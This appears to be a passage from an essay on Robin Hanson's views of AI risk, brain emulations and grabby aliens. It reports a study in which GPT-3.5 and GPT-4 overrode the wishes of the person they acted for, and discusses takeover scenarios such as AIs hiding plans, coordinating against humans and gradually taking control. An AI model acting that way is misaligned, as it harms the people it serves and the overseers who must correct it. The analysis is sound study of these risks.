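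Hanson did suggest one precaution, which he called foom liability. Legal rules would make developers pay for harms related to a sudden AI takeoff. Nobody can sue after an extinction, but Hanson argued that for each extreme disaster there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, and that courts could penalise those. Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023) records a first reaction that such rules would amount to a near-total ban on human-level AI.

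The case against waiting is that there may be no time to act once the danger is obvious. Shapira thought the tigers' only chance would have been to worry while humans were still telling stories around campfires. Hanson assumed there would be time between the first concrete warning and the point of no return, but no evidence so far shows how much.

The problem is now concrete enough to study. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults, including deception, in small models. Nobody could have done that work in 2008, so Hanson was partly right about the value of waiting. By the same reasoning, it is probably now time to use the resources he wanted to save.

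### Law before values

Hanson thought it was more important for AIs to obey the law than to share human values, which is what many researchers want to ensure. His 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* compares a future full of robots to a foreign country where you plan to retire. You won't have much to offer the locals, so you mainly need them to respect your property. Their values don't matter much if they get what they want by trading.

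On Bankless, Hanson argued that powerful AIs could have a reason to respect the property of people they no longer need. He compared them to workers, who could easily kill retired people and take their savings. Workers don't do this because everyone would then wonder who was next, and the institutions that keep the peace among workers would break down. If AIs use the same laws among themselves, they have the same reason to leave humans alone. A single all-powerful AI would have no such reason, which is why Hanson cared so much about there being many AIs.

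Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, found this "under-argued". He thought Hanson took for granted that laws protecting humans would still bind once AIs held most of the hard power. The comparison with retirement is also weaker than it looks, because workers expect to grow old and most have parents, while no AI will ever become human. AIs could rob humans and still trust one another if they all understood that the robbery would stop there. Many governments have kept the law for some of their people while taking everything from others.

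Giving AIs more to lose could strengthen Hanson's idea. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, Peter Salib argues that AIs with the right to make contracts, own property and sue would be less likely to attack humanity, because they could get what they wanted through trade and a war would put that at risk. Nobody has tested either proposal, because AIs don't yet own property or hold most of the power.

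### Whether smarter agents are harder to manage

Christiano worried about a slower disaster, in which AIs would become extremely good at whatever people can easily measure while the measures stopped reflecting what people want. For example, police systems might reduce complaints and create a false sense of security, and investors might rely on advisers who only made them feel that their money was doing good. Humans would lose control gradually, without any single moment of takeover.

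Hanson saw an AI takeover as an extreme version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to do what you want. According to Overcoming Bias, agents are harder to manage when they can hide what they know and do, when results are noisy, when few others could replace them, or when they can easily coordinate with one another. It does not list intelligence as a factor. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still modest. Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old hiring people to manage a fortune, and doubted that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

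This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous. But a more capable AI could make several items on Hanson's list worse, since it can hide more and coordinate better, and its owner may find nobody else able to do the work or check it. The standard models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. The child is safe with clever managers partly because adults would prosecute them for theft, but in Christiano's scenario AIs increasingly run the police too.

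S. Phelps and R. Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in the comments on that Overcoming Bias post, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the agent's role in a simple online shopping task. Both models overrode the wishes of the person they were working for. GPT-3.5 responded in more varied ways to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. So conflicts of this kind do occur, but two models are too few to show whether they get worse as AI gets smarter.

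### The future he did expect

Hanson described a bad outcome that would come from ordinary competition rather than a sudden takeover. He told Hanania that if the world stays competitive, the winners will eventually be descendants who are very different from us and probably don't share our values. He expected people to start making those descendants in factories relatively soon.

Hanson thought he could predict some of the values of artificial descendants. Humans care less about the distant future partly because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, which by his reckoning makes the next generation count for half as much. Artificial descendants that copied themselves whole would not have this reason to discount the future, and those that planned furthest ahead would tend to outcompete the rest. They would also want to reproduce for its own sake, whereas humans mostly want sex and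 status and have children as a result.

On Bankless, Hanson admitted that this future and Yudkowsky's have a lot in common. In both, our successors are far more intelligent than we are and want different things. The two futures differ in how fast the change comes, whether one agent or billions bring it about, how much values change, and whether anyone's property survives. Hanson expected AIs to keep some resemblance to us, because companies make them to fill jobs designed for people, and an AI lawyer has to talk somewhat like a lawyer. He also pointed out that people today have rejected much of what their ancestors valued most, including their religions and clan loyalty.

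Hanson still seems more concerned about falling fertility, and the cultural drift he blames for it, than about foom. On his university web page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he includes AI risk among his recent subjects but describes fertility and cultural drift as his focus.

Carlsmith thought Hanson was too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy would have roughly human values. He took Hanson's argument about value drift more seriously. If people's values would change beyond recognition even without AI, then anyone who fears strange values has reason to worry about our great-grandchildren too. But Carlsmith noticed that this could support the opposite of Hanson's conclusion, because someone who expects the default future to be worthless by their own standards has a reason to control it more. He was uneasy about that conclusion too.

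## Brain emulations and expanding aliens

Hanson has studied ems more closely than any other kind of artificial descendant. *The Age of Em* works out what standard economics and social science imply about a scenario in which ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. He told the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the scenario might not happen, but that any future with at least a 1% chance deserved its own book.

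### What an em needs

Hanson listed three technologies that engineers would need to emulate a brain, none of them good enough yet: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns the signals it receives into signals it sends. Engineers would scan a brain, work out from the scan which cells connect to which, represent each cell with the model for its type, and run the result.

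Engineers would not have to understand how the whole brain works to emulate it, just as with an emulator for an old console. Hanson told Horgan that they would only need to know how each cell type handles signals, and that engineers had already built working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

But according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which biological details a faithful emulation needs is still an open question. Hormones, the supporting cells around neurons, and the rules by which connections strengthen with use may all matter. Engineers could still build an emulation without a theory of thought, but they might have to model much more than electrical signals in each cell.

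### Wages and growth

Ems would change the economy mainly because their owners could copy them. Suppose an em accountant earns $60,000 a year, and its computer and power cost $5,000. Each copy makes a profit of $55,000, so owners make more copies. The extra accountants compete for the same work and push down the wage, and owners stop making copies only when the wage is close to $5,000. Human accountants would have to accept that wage too, or live on their investments. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of the few hundred people who turned out to be the most productive.

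Ems would also remove a limit on growth. In a standard textbook model, output depends on machines *K* and workers *L*:

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. When workers are also machines, factories can double both, and output doubles. The economy can then grow as fast as factories can make more hardware, including the hardware for more factories.

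Hanson used history to estimate how fast that might be. In work going back to 2000, he divided the past into growth modes, long eras in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady rate.

| Growth mode | Economy doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

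The range in the last row is fifteen years divided by 250 and by 60. A doubling time of about 24 years, which Hanson used in his essay on the innovation pause, gives a range of five weeks to five months. *The Age of Em* says the whole em era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Many ems would experience it as far longer, because a typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a person.

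Two speed-ups are very little evidence for a third, and they don't show what would cause it. The em argument offers a cause, but it works only if factories can, within weeks, make equipment worth as much as all existing equipment. Hanson argued against foom partly because a tank factory takes years to build. Faster thinkers would shorten the planning, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time.

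This would be a very fast takeoff, but not foom, because Hanson imagined billions of ems with many owners, trading with one another as the whole economy sped up.

The distinction matters less if one region starts early. Suppose a country enters the new growth mode six months before an equal rival and keeps its methods to itself. Six months of growth makes the leader about 2% richer if its economy doubles every fifteen years, but 64 times as rich if it doubles every month. Hanson's picture of a shared takeoff therefore requires trade and copying between regions to keep up with growth.

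### When ems might come, and how they differ from language models

Hanson told Horgan that the three technologies would probably be ready "within roughly a century", about the same timescale as in *The Age of Em*. He was vaguer in 2023, saying on Bankless that he expected our descendants to be almost entirely artificial within a thousand years. He has since become less hopeful about the timing.

One segment of Hanson's February 2024 interview with Labenz compared ems with language models, and the next compared human brains to legacy software, according to The Cognitive Revolution's chapter list. The second comparison fits the idea of an em as an emulator for a mind.

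Owners can copy language models as easily as they could copy ems, so the argument about wages and growth applies to any AI that can do nearly every job. Ems and language models would differ more in their motivations. Hanson expected ems to have mostly human desires because they would inherit the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave us, which language models do not inherit.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An em would either remember the event or say that it couldn't. They call the diary model a *simulation* because it matches a person's outputs without reproducing what caused them.

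### Brain emulation by the end of 2026

Nobody has built anything close to an em. The largest complete wiring map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) estimates that the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did part of the tracing. The previous large map, which FlyWire published in October 2024, covered 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the new map.

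In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and searched for food. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports 91% accuracy, measured on a handful of behaviours. The result supports Hanson's view that wiring plus simple cell models can produce behaviour nobody programmed. But the model's connections never change, so the fly can't learn or remember anything. A human em with the same limitation would be useless at work because it couldn't remember instructions.

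At the other extreme, researchers at Fudan University in 2024 simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. It didn't copy any particular person's brain, because the team, according to Schons, estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

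Hanson's three technologies have advanced unevenly:

- **Scanning** has improved the most. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons thinks automated checking could bring a first mouse map down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A first human map might cost about $100 billion.
- **Cell models** are held back by a lack of data. To set them correctly, researchers need recordings of what neurons do in a living brain, and the best recordings of a tiny worm with about 300 neurons capture only half of them, for a few minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that working out a neuron's function from its structure alone remains unsolved.
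- **Computers** are nearly good enough in scale but not in price. Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, that is $40,000 an hour. To compete with a person who earns $40 an hour, the cost would have to fall a thousandfold.

Schons guesses that a convincing human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s if emulations of small animals work first, but it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Nearly all of that range falls within the century Hanson gave. However, Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains instead of preserving one person's memories and personality. Hanson's economy needs copies of particular skilled workers, so a generic brain would first need something like schooling.

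Other projects aim to build brain models that may never become ems. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. That model could make good predictions without reproducing the brain's mechanisms, in which case it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

Competition from other AI is the more serious problem for the em scenario. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. AI systems already write software and prove theorems, while the best brain emulation is of a fly that can't learn. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up emulation as much as other fields, because the slow parts involve handling tissue. I expect Hanson's economic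 analysis of copying to hold up longer than his prediction that emulations will be what gets copied.

### Why humanity looks early

Hanson's other long-range model describes what civilisations do over billions of years. It starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared much too soon, which Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) set out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*.

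They assume that life has to get through several *hard steps* before it can produce a civilisation. These might include the first cell, photosynthesis and sexual reproduction. A step is hard if it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, step *i* takes *a*ᵢ years on average, and the planet lasts *T* years, the chance of completing them all is roughly:

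*P* ≈ *T*ⁿ ÷ (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The chance that a planet produces a civilisation grows in proportion to *T*ⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Cancer risk rises steeply with age for the same reason, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around small, long-lived stars can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear long after today. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity would be among the earliest 11% or so, assuming six hard steps.

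Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and no new civilisation can arise in a place they have taken, so civilisations like ours have to appear early or not at all.

### Three numbers and a prediction

Their model has three parameters, and they estimate each from something we can observe.

The *power* measures how steeply the rate of new civilisations rises over time, and it depends mainly on the number of hard steps. If a planet completes all its steps in time, the gaps between them and the time left at the end should all be about equal on average. Earth has a window of about 5.4 billion years for complex life, so with *e* steps, each gap should be 5.4 ÷ (*e* + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which gives *e* = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *e* = 12.5. Hanson and his co-authors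 use six as a cautious middle value and treat three to twelve as plausible.

The *birth constant* sets how common grabby civilisations are. If our descendants ever expand, they will probably start within ten million years, which is almost no time on this scale. So Hanson and colleagues treat today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. They think this works even if we never expand, just as you can estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump there, even if you never jump.

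Hanson and his co-authors infer that aliens expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see no sign of them in the sky. Hanson said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that if aliens spread at 1% of the speed of light, we would see huge altered spheres, bigger than the full moon. If they spread almost as fast as light, they would arrive soon after becoming visible, so hardly anyone would see them coming.

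With these numbers, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. On Bankless, Hanson said that roughly one grabby civilisation appears per million galaxies.

The model offers little hope of finding quieter civilisations nearby. For even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, there would have to be more than ten thousand quiet civilisations for each grabby one. A civilisation like ours would then have less than a one in ten thousand chance of ever expanding.

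### Objections to the model

Perhaps small stars can't support advanced life, because their planets often keep one side facing the star and flares may strip away the air. Hanson and colleagues reply that making such planets much less habitable wouldn't solve the puzzle unless nearly all of them were ruled out, which assumes that life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, for example, where most of these dangers matter less.

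"A reassessment of the 'hard-steps' model for the evolution of intelligent life", a 2025 paper by Daniel Mills and colleagues, raised a more basic challenge by arguing that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may have had to wait until Earth's air held enough oxygen, and then appeared fairly quickly. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, in lineages that died out. If they are right, Hanson's power could be much too high. Lowering it doesn't fully remove the puzzle, though, because even with a power of one, humanity would be in the earliest 1% if planets around small stars were as suitable as others and some lasted more than a trillion years.

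The puzzle also assumes that we should expect to be typical of all the civilisations that will ever exist. Someone who rejects this can answer that some civilisations will be early and we happen to be one of them. I find this objection the hardest to settle, because astronomical observations can't show which group we should count ourselves in.

*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) offers a different explanation for the silence, that species that advertise themselves may get wiped out and sensible ones may hide. This conflicts with Hanson's assumption that only another grabby civilisation can displace a grabby one. But the attackers would have to stop every expanding species, since one that escaped could fill the sky.

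The authors say their model is probably oversimplified. It assumes every civilisation expands at the same speed, and its power law fits less well if humanity is among the very first. It is also hard to test, because the predicted meeting is so far away. If aliens alter their surroundings only subtly, astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky, but we could then no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they expand.

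### From a ban on AI to a quiet civilisation

On Bankless, Hanson brought up aliens while explaining why he opposed a pause in AI development. He thought the world's elites increasingly agree on what to forbid, and gave nuclear power and human genetic engineering as examples. If AI joined the list, he argued, people might get used to deciding together, as a world, how strange their descendants may become, and this could last for thousands of years. Such a world would have a strong reason to forbid interstellar colonies, because it couldn't control the colonists and their descendants could come back as rivals. Humanity would then become a "quiet" civilisation, one that doesn't spread to other stars.

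Hanson conceded that the alternative, expansion, would bring conflict and ugly waste, erase much of the untouched universe, and leave people feeling alienated from the world around them.

The link to AI policy is weak. A society could pause AI for twenty years and still settle other stars a million years later, and the model allows ten million years. Hanson needs evidence that one ban makes the next more likely, but his examples show only that some bans last for decades.

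Hanson also said that any aliens we meet will "almost surely" be artificial. Hoffman, one of the hosts, compared them to an AI that turns everything it reaches into paperclips. Hanson was slightly more hopeful. He said a grabby civilisation might preserve us, though possibly by freeze-drying us, because quiet civilisations would be so rare. It could study us to learn what other aliens are like before it meets them.

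### Does an empty sky tell us anything about AI doom?

An AI strong enough to overthrow its makers could probably spread through space too, and we would see its work instead of theirs. This is the standard reply to the suggestion that we see no aliens because AI usually destroys the civilisations that build it.

We can test this reply with a simple model. Suppose *N* civilisations have reached advanced AI in places where we would now see any expansion. A fraction *q* of them suffer AI doom. The AI then expands with probability *a*, while civilisations that avoid doom expand with probability *b*. If the cases are independent and expansion is fairly rare, the chance of an empty sky is about:

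*P* = e^(−*N*[*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*])

If *a* equals *b*, then *q* drops out and the reply is right that the sky gives no evidence about AI doom. But if only 10% of the AIs expand, compared with 50% of surviving civilisations, and *N* is 10, an empty sky is about 25 times as likely when doom happens to 90% of civilisations as when it happens to 10%. If *N* is 0.1, it is only 3% more likely.

The reply therefore works best against foom, because an AI that had outgrown the rest of the world could presumably build spacecraft and would have uses for more matter. It works less well against cruder disasters. An AI that helped someone release a deadly virus, and then stopped when the power stations failed, would never spread into space where other civilizations might see it.

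Hanson's own model weakens the evidence further. If expansion is close to the speed of light, *N* is tiny, because we could see very few civilisations that hadn't already reached us. The sky would look empty whether AI doom was common or rare. The model isn't reassuring about AI either, because it includes expanding civilisations whether or not their founders survived, so every one of them could be an AI that killed its makers.
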